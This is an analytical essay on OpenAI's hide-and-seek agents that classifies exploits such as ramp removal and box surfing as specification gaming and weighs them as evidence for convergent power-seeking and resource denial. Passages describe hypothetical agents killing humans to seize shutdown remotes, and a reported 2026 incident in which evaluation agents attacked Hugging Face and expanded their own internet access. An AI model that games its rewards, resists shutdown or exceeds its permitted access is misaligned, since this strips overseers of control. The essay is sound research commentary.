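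Hiders had a third way to deny seekers the ramps. Quanta Magazine shows them keeping ramps inside their forts, which requires only ordinary dragging. A fourth way would have been possible in some games, since OpenAI varied whether the arena had outer walls. Where there were none, a hider could in principle have pushed a ramp over the open edge, which would have left the seekers just as badly off without any simulator error.

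### Surprise

It is easier to agree that ramp removal is an exploit than to say why. A behaviour can surprise the designers without being an exploit. Baker and colleagues expected neither ramp removal nor surf defence, yet surf defence relies only on locking boxes, which the rules openly allow. In one variant of the game, hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in. The researchers call this "completely surprising", although it took only pushing and building.

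Board games offer clearer cases because they have no hidden physics. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's makers, on a famous move the Go program played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players suspected the operator of a mistake. AlphaGo had found a good move that people had overlooked, and the rules of Go had no flaw to exploit.

Surprise also wears off. Once OpenAI had seen one group of seekers surf, the next group's surfing was no longer unexpected, but it used the same loophole. Surprise is better as a reason to investigate, since an unexpected behaviour could be a problem or a promising sign. According to Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, Baker told IEEE Spectrum that unexpected behaviours could be a safety problem in more complex environments. He also saw a "hopeful takeaway"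 in them, because they suggest that AI might solve difficult problems.

### Broken physics

An exploit might be defined as a behaviour that could not happen in the real world, and OpenAI's publicity leaned this way. In a tweet reproduced by The Sociable, the company said its agents had developed six strategies, "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". That is a fair description of ramp removal, but it doesn't fit the last two of the six strategies, surfing and surf defence, which both obey the simulated physics.

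If an exploit is any behaviour that real physics would not allow, then locking is as much an exploit as surfing. A hider locks a box with one action, without a bolt or chain. Seekers then cannot move the box however hard they push, but any hider can release it at once. A lock that favours one team is realistic enough, since a padlock opens only for people who have the key. But OpenAI's programmers wrote this lock as a rule on top of the physics engine, as they did the rule that lets agents push themselves along. Ordinary walking depends on that second rule, so a strict physical standard would make every step an agent takes an exploit.

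The standard also misses exploits that are physically sound. A hider that runs away for ever behind a box breaks no physical law. Dharna and colleagues include an experiment in which the exploit happened in real hardware, so it could not have broken physics. In that experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to configure a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They withheld capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn good scores.

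A narrower version of the criterion would count only violations of the physics that the designers meant to simulate. Ramp removal would still qualify. Quanta Magazine writes that the simulator prevented impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, and a ramp passing through a wall is plainly the same kind of impossibility. But applying this version requires knowing what the designers meant to simulate, so the laws of physics alone can't determine whether a behaviour is an exploit.

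### Misused actions

Another possibility is that an exploit uses an action for something other than its purpose, but this would cover box surfing and not ramp removal or ramp launching. OpenAI presumably gave agents the grab action so that they could take objects along, not ride on them. Ramp removal involves no misuse, because hiders push a ramp in order to move it and the fault lies in the wall. Ramp launching involves none either, since ramps are meant to get agents off the floor.

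By this criterion, much of what the researchers hoped to see would also count as an exploit. Baker and colleagues count the uses that agents found for objects as a main result. A hider uses the same action to lock a box in the wall of its fort and to lock a spare box across the arena, and nothing in the rules makes the first use the proper one.

### What the designers would remove

Designers usually try to remove exploits, and OpenAI added a penalty for leaving the play area to stop endless running. But it left surfing in an environment it released, even though Baker and colleagues call the behaviour unwanted. They don't explain why, but the last two stages depend on surfing, which was a good reason to keep it.

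OpenAI also removed behaviours that were not exploits. In the simpler version of the game, which had one fixed room and was made for illustration, agents could lock boxes but not ramps. That restriction does not make ramp locking any less legitimate in the main game.

Designers' goals determine which behaviours they want removed. In *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that a researcher testing a learning algorithm may not care whether it wins through a loophole. Finding the loophole may even be a good sign, because only an effective algorithm can do so. The same behaviour is a failure for someone who wants the task done as intended.

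A walking robot described by Dharna and colleagues illustrates the difference. The standard simulation ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule because they wanted to find as many ways of moving as possible. The robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, its feet rarely touching the ground. Most users of the simulation keep the rule, which prevents this movement, but Batra's team was looking for the movements it excludes.

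### Correcting the flaw

A more useful test is to name the supposed flaw, imagine that the designers had corrected only that, and ask whether the behaviour would still work. If the walls were reliably solid, no ramp would leave the arena through one. If an agent's push also acted backwards on whatever it stood on, a loose box would no longer carry a seeker. If the floor had an edge, no hider could run away for ever. Locking ramps and spare boxes would still work after all three corrections, as would trapping the seekers.

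This test still relies on the designers' intentions, because nothing counts as a flaw unless the environment was supposed to be different. The intention is obvious for the walls, and OpenAI made it explicit for the edge of the arena by adding the penalty. It is less clear for the move action, so although surfing is an exploit, the case for calling it one is weaker than for ramp removal. Baker and colleagues blame surfing on inaccurate design, which is good evidence that they did not mean to allow it. However, OpenAI chose to let agents push themselves, and one could argue that surfing is simply a consequence of that choice.

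### Three published classifications

Baker and colleagues cite *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, for earlier examples of unwanted behaviour. Digital evolution applies variation and selection to computer programs and simulated creatures. Lehman is also an author of *AI Finds A Way*, which Dharna and colleagues call a sequel. Both collections choose cases largely because they are surprising. In one of the older anecdotes, a six-legged robot turned upside down and moved quickly without putting its feet on the ground. This doesn't require a fault in the simulator, and it is surprising because an observer would assume that walking requires feet. Surf defence would fit in such a collection as well as ramp removal would. Choosing cases for surprise is reasonable in a book of surprises, but it doesn't help anyone decide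 which ones are exploits.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their main example, a robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. The specification includes the training environment as well as the reward, and exploiting simulator bugs is one class of specification gaming. They describe the underlying problem as a "failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers relied on a false assumption about the world, often without noticing that they had made it. The assumption that walls stop ramps is a good example.

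Their definition fits hide-and-seek awkwardly. Box surfing lets seekers see hiders and removing ramps helps hiders stay out of sight, so both behaviours serve the intended outcomes of the game. The upturned block, by contrast, leaves the red block off the blue one. The definition fits hide-and-seek only if the intended outcome includes the means, so that seekers are supposed to find hiders in ways a person might. This reading is defensible, because OpenAI did want skills relevant to humans, but it makes surfing a failure of the experiment's purpose rather than of the game's.

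Krakovna and colleagues also write that they have no objective way to distinguish desirable unexpected solutions from undesirable ones. They place these solutions on a spectrum, with AlphaGo's move at the desirable end and the upturned block at the other. Surfing would fall somewhere in the middle. It is inventive, wins games and prompted the hiders to develop a new defence, but no one could use it outside the simulation.

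Dharna and colleagues group cases by what went wrong. In the first group, the reward is flawed and the agent earns it without doing what the designers wanted. In the second, the reward may be sound but the environment contains glitches or lacks constraints. Hide-and-seek goes into the second group, which fits it better than DeepMind's definition because membership in the group doesn't require the seekers to have missed their goal.

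Dharna and colleagues run into difficulty when they use the remedy to decide between the groups. They say that endless running could have gone into either, and that they put it under flawed environments because OpenAI changed both the reward and the arena. Their example from StarCraft II, a computer war game, shows the problem more clearly. Learning agents that each controlled one unit in a battle found that they could leave the area where the learning program had control. The game's own program, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues write that the case would have belonged among the flawed rewards if the researchers had punished the agents for leaving instead.

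Ramp removal could change groups in the same way. It would count as a fault of the environment if better collision calculations fixed it. But in the one-room game, OpenAI penalised agents for taking objects outside the play area, and using that penalty to fix ramp removal in the main game would make it a fault of the reward. The hiders' behaviour would be the same in both cases. Sorting by remedy is useful to an engineer who has to choose one, and Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy. But it is unsatisfactory as an account of how the behaviour works, because the classification depends on which fix is chosen afterwards.

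### Means and effects

The table below separates behaviours by their effect on an opponent, which none of the three classifications does, and shows separately how each behaviour works. "Access" means getting into a position from which a seeker can see the hiders, and "evasion" means staying out of the seekers' sight or reach.

| Behaviour | Means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fort building | Intended action | Evasion, with some denial |
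| Ramp locking | Intended action | Denial |
| Locking spare boxes | Intended action | Denial |
| Ramp removal | Simulator error | Denial |
| Box surfing | Design loophole | Access |
| Ramp launching | Probably simulator error | Probably access |
| Endless running | Design loophole | Evasion |

Hiders deny seekers resources through both an intended action and a simulator error, and they evade seekers through both an intended action and a loophole. So we can't infer a behaviour's effect from the fact that it is an exploit. We also can't tell from the table which combinations are common, because it includes only behaviours that somebody found striking enough to describe.

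Several entries in the table are debatable. Fort building counts mainly as evasion, because the hiders use the boxes as walls and denying them to the seekers is a side effect. A stricter table would leave out the denial. Under a looser definition, closing any door would count as denying the seekers the room behind it, but the term would then cover nearly everything a hider does.

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI intended agents to be able to lock ramps. Ramps were lockable in the main game but not in the one-room version, so someone must have chosen this, and ramp defence did not surprise the team. The evidence that the team intended hiders to lock spare boxes is thinner, since surf defence did surprise them. But they had provided a lock that works on any box, wherever it stands, and had only failed to predict when hiders would want to use it.

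Both entries for ramp launching are uncertain. The evidence for a simulator error is slight, and the list that Packt Hub reproduced describes seekers launching themselves upwards but doesn't specify whether they landed inside a fort. If they never did, launching gave them at most a brief view over a wall.

A hider that runs endlessly uses its box as a screen the whole time. This could also count as denial, because the hider carries off a box that the seekers might have used, but every game has at least three boxes, so losing one would seldom matter to them. The rules let agents go wherever they could push themselves, which supports calling the behaviour a "design loophole", although one could object that the infinite floor is an omission and that nobody wrote a rule permitting hiders to run for ever.

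## What convergent resource denial means, and why an opposed game complicates it

Hiders gain from locking a ramp only because the seekers can no longer use it. Some writers on AI risk expect capable agents to end up competing for resources. The locked ramps look like an early example, although most of these writers' arguments are about getting resources and only a few are about keeping them from others.

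### Acquiring a resource and denying it

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all intelligent agents would develop the same few "drives". *Toy model*, a post from the discussion site LessWrong, lists them: agents would improve themselves, be rational, protect their goals from change, avoid counterfeit success, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the version that later writers usually quote. He wrote that some goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

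Omohundro's list includes acquiring resources but not denying them to others. An agent acquires a resource by gaining the use of it, and denies it by causing another agent to lose that use. A single act often does both, as when hiders lock a box into the wall of a fort.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model in which acquiring resources harms others only as a side effect. As the philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the model divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to maximize its total utility. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would do more for it elsewhere. Anyone living in a drained region would lose out, but the agent takes the resources in order to use them.

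Convergent resource denial, in the strict sense, is the stronger claim that agents with many different final goals would do better if others lost resources, even resources those agents could not use themselves.

### Power as the average of what an agent could achieve

The best-known attempt to prove part of the convergence thesis comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal, in their model, is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state the agent might be in. For each goal they work out V\*, the largest discounted total of reward that the agent could collect from its present state s. They then average over many possible goals:

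POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front rescales the result to the scale of a single reward. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying this by the fraction gives 1.

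Suppose that an agent can move in one step to any of n outcomes and then stay there for ever. Its POWER is then simply the average value of its best outcome. If the outcomes have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of them is below x only when all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The average of the best is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

If a seeker can choose among three outcomes, each with a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best one has an average reward of 0.75. If one of those outcomes requires a ramp and hiders lock the ramp away, the best of the remaining two has an average reward of about 0.67.

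The average loss of 1/12 is spread unevenly across the seeker's possible goals. For two-thirds of them, the ramp outcome was not the best one, so the seeker loses nothing. For the other third, it loses 1/4 on average. The loss also depends on how many outcomes the agent has. Removing one of n outcomes causes an average loss of 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 1/6 for an agent with two outcomes and less than 1/100 for an agent with ten. Denial therefore does the most damage to an agent with few other options, such as a seeker facing a closed fort.

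Turner and colleagues prove that in certain kinds of environment, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Roughly, if the possible futures after one action include a copy of the possible futures after another, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" here means most of the ways the same set of rewards could be distributed among states.

These results concern the agent's own options, with any other agents counted as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This conjecture covers agents that deprive others by taking resources for themselves, but not a hider that locks a ramp it will never climb.

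### What exactly opposed rewards explain

Resource denial is unsurprising in hide-and-seek because the game is effectively zero-sum. At every step, each seeker receives the opposite of each hider's reward, apart from the penalty for leaving the play area. Teams can differ in size, so the rewards don't always add up to zero across all agents, but whatever is good for one team is equally bad for the other.

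Suppose that the seekers choose a plan y from a set Y, the hiders choose a plan x from a set X, and u(x, y) is a seeker's score. The score that the seekers can guarantee, however well the hiders reply, is

v(Y) = max over y in Y of [ min over x in X of u(x, y) ].

Locking the ramps removes some of the seekers' plans and leaves a smaller set Y′. The best plan in Y′ can't be better than the best plan in the full set Y, so removing options can't raise the value the seekers can guarantee, and v(Y′) ≤ v(Y). The same holds if the players may choose their plans at random. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' guarantees then add up to zero, so any fall in what the seekers can guarantee is an equal rise in what the hiders can guarantee.

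In the earlier example of a fort breached after 40 rewarded steps, a lock that prevents the breach raises each hider's score by 208 points and lowers each seeker's by the same amount. The hiders can learn to use the lock simply because it improves their score, without any general preference for controlling resources.

The argument assumes that denial has no downside for the hiders, but locking takes time they could spend building a fort. It also concerns only guaranteed outcomes, so it doesn't cover opponents that play badly. For example, a half-trained seeker that wastes time at a useless ramp might do better without it.

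When players' rewards aren't opposed, losing an option can even be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly can't steer, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash, so disabling an opponent's steering would be a poor way to win.

Hiders that lock ramps are doing what any good player of an opposed game would do, so their behaviour is not evidence that agents with unrelated goals would deny each other resources.

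### The same toy case with three kinds of goals

A small extension of the toy case shows how much the relation between the agents' goals matters. Agent B picks whichever of three outcomes it values most. Agent A gets the outcome B picks, but can first remove one of the three without penalty. All values again lie between 0 and 1. If the goals are opposed, A receives 1 minus B's value.

| A's goals compared with B's | A removes nothing | A removes an outcome at random | A removes the outcome that suits it best to remove |
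|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Opposed | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The middle column gives A's average when A only reduces B's options. This helps A if their goals are opposed and hurts A if they are identical. If the goals are unrelated, it makes no difference, because B's favourite outcome is random with respect to A's goal whether B chooses from two outcomes or three.

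In the last column, A knows what each outcome is worth to both agents. When their goals are unrelated, A removes B's favourite option whenever it prefers B's second choice. A gains about 0.17 on average, while B's average falls from 0.75 to about 0.63. So agents can have a reason to deny each other options even if nobody has set their goals against each other. But A has this reason only if B's choice affects it and it knows which of B's options threaten it.

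The zero-sum objection therefore holds for hide-and-seek, but it doesn't show that denial happens only in opposed games. Models without opposed goals are a better test.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) ran such a test in *Instrumental convergence*, placing two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H represents a human and Agent A a powerful AI. The researchers drew each agent's rewards separately and at random from the range 0 to 1, so the two agents' goals were unrelated.

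H learned first, while A moved at random. The researchers then froze what H had learned and trained A against it. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions, calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 combinations of positions, and measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

The correlation was negative in every version reported for the maze. It was −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.1, which makes agents value almost only the next step, and −0.32 with a factor of 0.99. H generally had more POWER when A stood somewhere with few exits. A had more POWER when it had many exits, but H's position made little difference to A's POWER.

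In these first versions the agents could pass through each other. Harris and simonsdsuo then barred them from occupying the same cell, so that one could block the other. For the short-sighted agents, the correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.45. Each agent lost POWER when the other stood next to it, so both had an interest in keeping apart. For example, H had been better off with A beside it in the corridor than with A at a junction (0.680 against 0.653). Under the new rule, H was better off with A at the junction (0.651 against 0.640), because a neighbour in the corridor blocked its path.

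For the far-sighted agents, the same rule strengthened the negative correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. A's POWER was highest when H was inside the dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and A was close enough to shut H in. H's POWER was low in those positions.

This is much closer to ramp locking than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is. The position is valuable because it limits what H can do, not because A needs the dead end for itself. Blocking also required foresight. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed, in unpublished results, that its advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. OpenAI's factor of 0.998 gives 500 steps, more than two games of hide-and-seek.

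The way the researchers defined the rewards probably explains why A gains from trapping H, even though their goals are unrelated. They drew a separate reward for each pair of positions, so the value of every cell to A changes whenever H moves. Trapping H makes these changes less frequent, and A may also be able to hold H where it suits A best. This is the "unrelated" row of the toy case, in which an agent cares about the other's choice and can restrict it.

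But that makes the maze rather unusual. Each agent's reward depends directly, at every moment, on where the other is standing. By contrast, someone making tea usually doesn't mind which room a stranger is in. The experiment supports the claim that unrelated goals can lead to denial when each agent's success depends on what the other does, but it doesn't show how often that condition holds outside the maze.

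Harris and simonsdsuo also describe their findings as existence proofs that rest on anecdotal examples, and they note that real rewards are sparser than theirs. H never adapts to A, whereas the hiders and seekers learned against each other throughout. A correlation of −0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in POWER, so many positions must have been good or bad for both agents at once.

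In a smaller, 3 × 3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was no longer negative once the correlation between their rewards reached only about 0.2. The rewards of OpenAI's two teams are completely opposed, with a correlation of −1.

### Four agents and two remote controls

*Toy model* varies the agents' goals one at a time. In its starting scenario, agent A's goal is to have exactly one box on a marked square, while agent B earns a reward for every box that gets there. B would do best to run A over and then keep pushing boxes.

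The post then adds three variants of B. One has exactly the opposite goal to B, one has the same goal as A, and one only wants to keep the A agents safe. There are now two A agents, one holding a remote control that can switch off the B-type agents and the other holding one that can change their goals. An agent that runs over an A takes its remote. The arena also contains winged shoes, which make an agent faster, and a crystal ball, which helps an agent predict what others will do.

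The post calls its results with a single B-type agent in the arena "only mildly supportive" of convergence. The agent with A's own goal would attack the A agents only if it feared they might stop it too early, or if it could attack without risk. The protective agent would kill one A to stop it from endangering the other, for example by building a dangerous new agent.

The case becomes stronger when all four agents share the arena and the A agents sometimes press buttons at random. Three of the four would then want to kill both A agents and take their remotes, while the fourth would kill only one. They would do this even if each remote could affect only the agent that took it. The agent would take the remote and never press it, just as a hider locks a ramp and never climbs it.

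One of those three agents has the same goal as A but still denies A the remote, because A might use it clumsily. Opposed goals therefore can't be the whole explanation for denial. This adds to the maze results by showing how denial could arise between agents that disagree only about who should be in control.

It is weaker evidence than the maze, though, because nobody trained these agents, and the post's claims about what each would want rest on reasoning alone. The arena also gives the A agents, the weakest players, devices that can switch off or rewrite everybody else, so it isn't surprising that the others want those devices.

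### Doubts about the theorems

Thorstad distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. One is that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve many different goals, and the other is that agents will probably pursue those things. The first doesn't imply the second, because most agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for AI catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

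OpenAI's experiment provides little evidence about the gap between the first two claims. A hider's reward depends only on visibility and staying in bounds, so training favours locking a ramp whenever that improves the hider's score, regardless of fairness or welfare. Agents with broader values, such as concern for fairness, might recognise the same advantage and still leave the ramp unlocked.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes more specific objections to the results of Turner and colleagues, including one about how their theorem counts states. In many models, being shut down is a single state that an agent can never leave, so it offers few options and most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which an agent can move around for ever but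 never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but he points out that it gives up the method of counting states that produced the original result. The toy case has the same weakness. Describing one of the seeker's three outcomes as ten separate ones with independent values gives the seeker twelve outcomes in total. Losing the ramp then lowers the seeker's expected value by about 0.006 instead of 0.083, although nothing in the arena has changed.

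Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. A person isn't likely to commit a crime even if most ways of shuffling their values would turn them into a criminal. Upbringing, learning and competent training processes don't shuffle values at random. The objection applies directly to hide-and-seek. OpenAI chose the reward and it is publicly known, so an average over other rewards can't explain why these hiders lock ramps.

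Turner and colleagues anticipate some of this. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and they leave it to later work to extend their theory from optimal agents to trained ones. They also say that their results do not depend on uncertainty about an agent's goal. But even when the goal is known, the results describe what would be true of most rearrangements of it, a step that Thorstad questions.

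Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. An agent that disempowers everyone else may lose options of its own, because it has fewer agents to deal with. This matters for resource denial in particular, since what an agent can achieve sometimes depends on what others can do.

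To support his doubts, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked it to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer is limited evidence of how it would act. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote a report on the incident, said that the agents had also worked to improve their internet access because it might be generally useful. If she is right, trained agents sometimes pursue a resource for its general usefulness. However, that would be acquisition rather than denial, since one agent can gain internet access without depriving another of it.

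### A more general defence, and what it leaves open

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis without relying on discounted rewards. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are almost entirely unknown to us. He defines one position as giving the agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position, and something else. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If the extra possibilities extend what it can do in every direction, as more money or energy might, it will almost certainly choose that position.

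This definition avoids the Dreamland problem because it depends on whether one set of possibilities contains the other, not on how many states somebody divides an outcome into. Tarsney also answers Gallow's complaint that some definitions make the value of power trivial. His results imply that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power, which is a substantive prediction about behaviour.

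However, real options seldom contain one another so neatly. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could work for every agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, where its chance of a good outcome is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, where that chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

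Hiders resemble the agent that finds only one outcome bad, since they do equally well wherever they are out of sight. They therefore benefit from being able to rule an outcome out. A seeker outside a closed fort is more like the agent with only one good outcome, and it needs a way to make that outcome more likely. The comparison is loose, but it may help explain why the hiders specialised in denying resources and the seekers in gaining access.

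Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. Power in his sense need not be scarce. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with anything the others suggest, so each has complete power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, but he doesn't work out when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal. He also doesn't argue that future AI systems will have random goals, so Thorstad's objection about shuffled values still stands.

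### Which behaviours fit

Of the behaviours in hide-and-seek, ramp locking is the best match for convergent resource denial. The seekers lose the use of the ramp, and that loss alone benefits the hiders. In Tarsney's terms, the hiders can still do nearly everything they could do before, because any of them can release the ramp later, and they can now also count on the ramp staying where they put it. A ramp that stays put would be useful for many goals besides hiding. A team that had to keep a ramp in one corner, or wanted to climb it later, would have reason to lock it if others might move it.

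The denial itself is less clearly convergent. A hider that only wanted to climb the ramp later would lose little if seekers climbed it too, and wouldn't need a lock that stopped others from moving it in the meantime. Hiders in OpenAI's game want to keep seekers away from the ramp because seekers can earn reward by using it.

Locking a box into the wall of a fort is mainly resource acquisition, which we would expect from Omohundro's list. Locking a spare box across the arena is a purer case of denial, but it also depends more on the opposed rewards. If the hiders lost nothing when the seekers succeeded, few goals would give them a reason to go and lock it.

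Ramp removal is a clear case of denial but a poor example of convergence. Hiders who force a ramp out through the wall presumably can't get it back, so they give up an option to take one from the seekers. Under the theorem of Turner and colleagues, most goals favour keeping options open, so a team that might later want the ramp would do better to lock it. Removal makes sense for hiders because nothing they are rewarded for requires a ramp.

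Box surfing fits the broader thesis about power better than ramp removal does, although it isn't denial, since the hiders keep every object they had. A seeker that can ride over walls can reach new places, which would help with almost any goal that involved getting somewhere or seeing something. It doesn't matter here that surfing relies on a loophole, because the definitions of power take the rules of the environment as they are.

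## Denial when the rules and rewards are changed

If resource denial helps with many different goals, it should reappear when the goals and the available actions change. The appendix of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes several variants of hide-and-seek that come close to testing this. In one, hiders cannot lock ramps. In others, they can earn reward by eating food, or have to keep food away from the seekers. OpenAI's researchers built these variants for illustration, or to see where hiders would build and how large their structures would be, rather than to test for denial.

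### A ramp that nobody can lock

In the one-room game, agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. The room has one or two doors, whose positions change from game to game. Two boxes start inside the room, the seekers start outside it, and the only ramp may start inside or outside.

Hiders first learn to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them there. Seekers then learn to drag the ramp to the room's outer wall and jump in. In the main game, hiders respond by locking the ramp at the edge of the arena, but here a seeker could drag it back. The only place hiders can keep the ramp out of reach is inside the room with the doors blocked, so they pull it in before blocking the doors.

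The hiders end up with a ramp they never climb. They would be just as safe if it disappeared, so this is denial, although it looks like acquisition to someone who sees only the preparation phase. Games in which the ramp starts inside the room are less informative, because hiders then deny it to the seekers just by closing the doors, which they would do anyway.

Hiders also learned ramp defence in versions of the one-room game run by Kanitscheider and Edwards and by Chen and colleagues, so the result doesn't depend on a single study. But in Kanitscheider and Edwards's larger arena with randomly placed objects, seekers learned to use the ramp in 60% of training runs, while hiders learned ramp defence in only a quarter. More than half of the runs in which seekers used the ramp therefore ended without ramp defence, though longer training might have narrowed the gap.

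### Food as a second reward

In another variant, hiders can also earn reward by eating food. OpenAI placed five food pellets close together near the middle of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet that a hider eats gives every hider +1 per step, and the pellets don't run out. A hider can eat only when it is near the food and can see it, and no seeker can see any of the hiders.

In the episode Baker and colleagues illustrate, the hiders lock the ramps at the boundary of the play area, build a fort around the food and eat inside it. Training went through the same first four stages as the main game. Food consumption fell while the seekers got better at chasing and rose when the hiders learned to build forts. It levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, then rose again when the hiders learned to defend against them.

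The food makes a breach much more expensive. Suppose that this game also has 144 rewarded steps, and that the hiders eat all five pellets whenever they are out of sight. If the fort holds, each hider earns 144 × 6 = 864 points. If it falls after 40 steps and a seeker keeps a hider in view from then on, each earns

40 × 6 − 104 = 136.

The breach costs 728 points, compared with 208 in the main game, so most of what a locked ramp now protects is food.

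This variant comes closer to convergence than OpenAI's others, because locking a ramp serves two different rewards. But the hiders kept their old reward for staying out of sight, which had been enough to produce ramp locking without any food. The rule against eating in full view also makes the seekers a threat to the hiders' food supply, although the seekers get no reward for food. If hiders could eat in full view and had no other reward, they would have no reason to lock ramps, because a seeker on a ramp would not reduce their reward.

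The zero-sum objection applies to this game almost unchanged, because hiders still do better out of sight and seekers still do better with a hider in view. The game is not strictly zero-sum, though, since the seekers lose nothing extra when the hiders eat.

### Food that moves

OpenAI also tried a version with no ramps and a single food pellet. The pellet disappears when a hider comes close, and a new one appears elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating without being seen, three hiders have to enclose the whole square with eight elongated boxes.

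Hiders learned to do this after about 45 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's. They needed only 15 billion when the sides were a sixth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

This game had no ramps for hiders to deny, but it is relevant to resource acquisition, which theories of convergence predict more directly than denial. The hiders gave up food, a rewarding resource, when enclosing it would have taken 25% more wall than they had managed before. They may have been unable to build a fort that large, or training may have settled on the small fort before finding a better one. In either case, the food's usefulness was not enough to make them pursue it.

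### Trapping the seekers

The food-protection game changes the rewards more drastically, since agents earn nothing for hiding or finding. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square. Each pellet that a seeker collects gives every seeker +3, and the hiders' reward is the negative of the seekers', so each seeker can earn up to 150 points and each hider can score at most zero.

After about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trap them there with elongated boxes. Two hiders push while the third follows at a distance. Once the seekers are in the corner, the third quickly fetches a box and closes the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible.

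Geometry may explain why the large fort never appeared. Each side of the food square is two-thirds as long as a side of the arena, so a fort around the whole square would need walls with a total length of 2.7 arena sides. In the game with moving food, hiders had eight boxes instead of seven, yet they gave up on a square whose walls needed a total length of only one arena side. A corner trap needs far less material because the arena's walls form two of its sides. The comparison between the two games assumes that their arenas and boxes were about the same size.

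The trap also suits the game's timing because, once closed, it keeps working after the hiders can no longer move. A game lasts 200 steps. The first 100 are preparation, and the hiders cannot move during the last 60, so they have only 40 steps to respond to seekers that are free to move.

OpenAI penalised hiders by −1 for being too close to the wall after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. Without this penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers after 35 billion samples, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took 140 billion samples. The hiders then stayed near the centre, away from the wall, and used an elongated box to push the seekers towards the corner. This change of method is more informative than the doubling from 35 to 70 to 140 billion samples, which may be partly chance because Baker and colleagues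 don't give a number of runs for each version.

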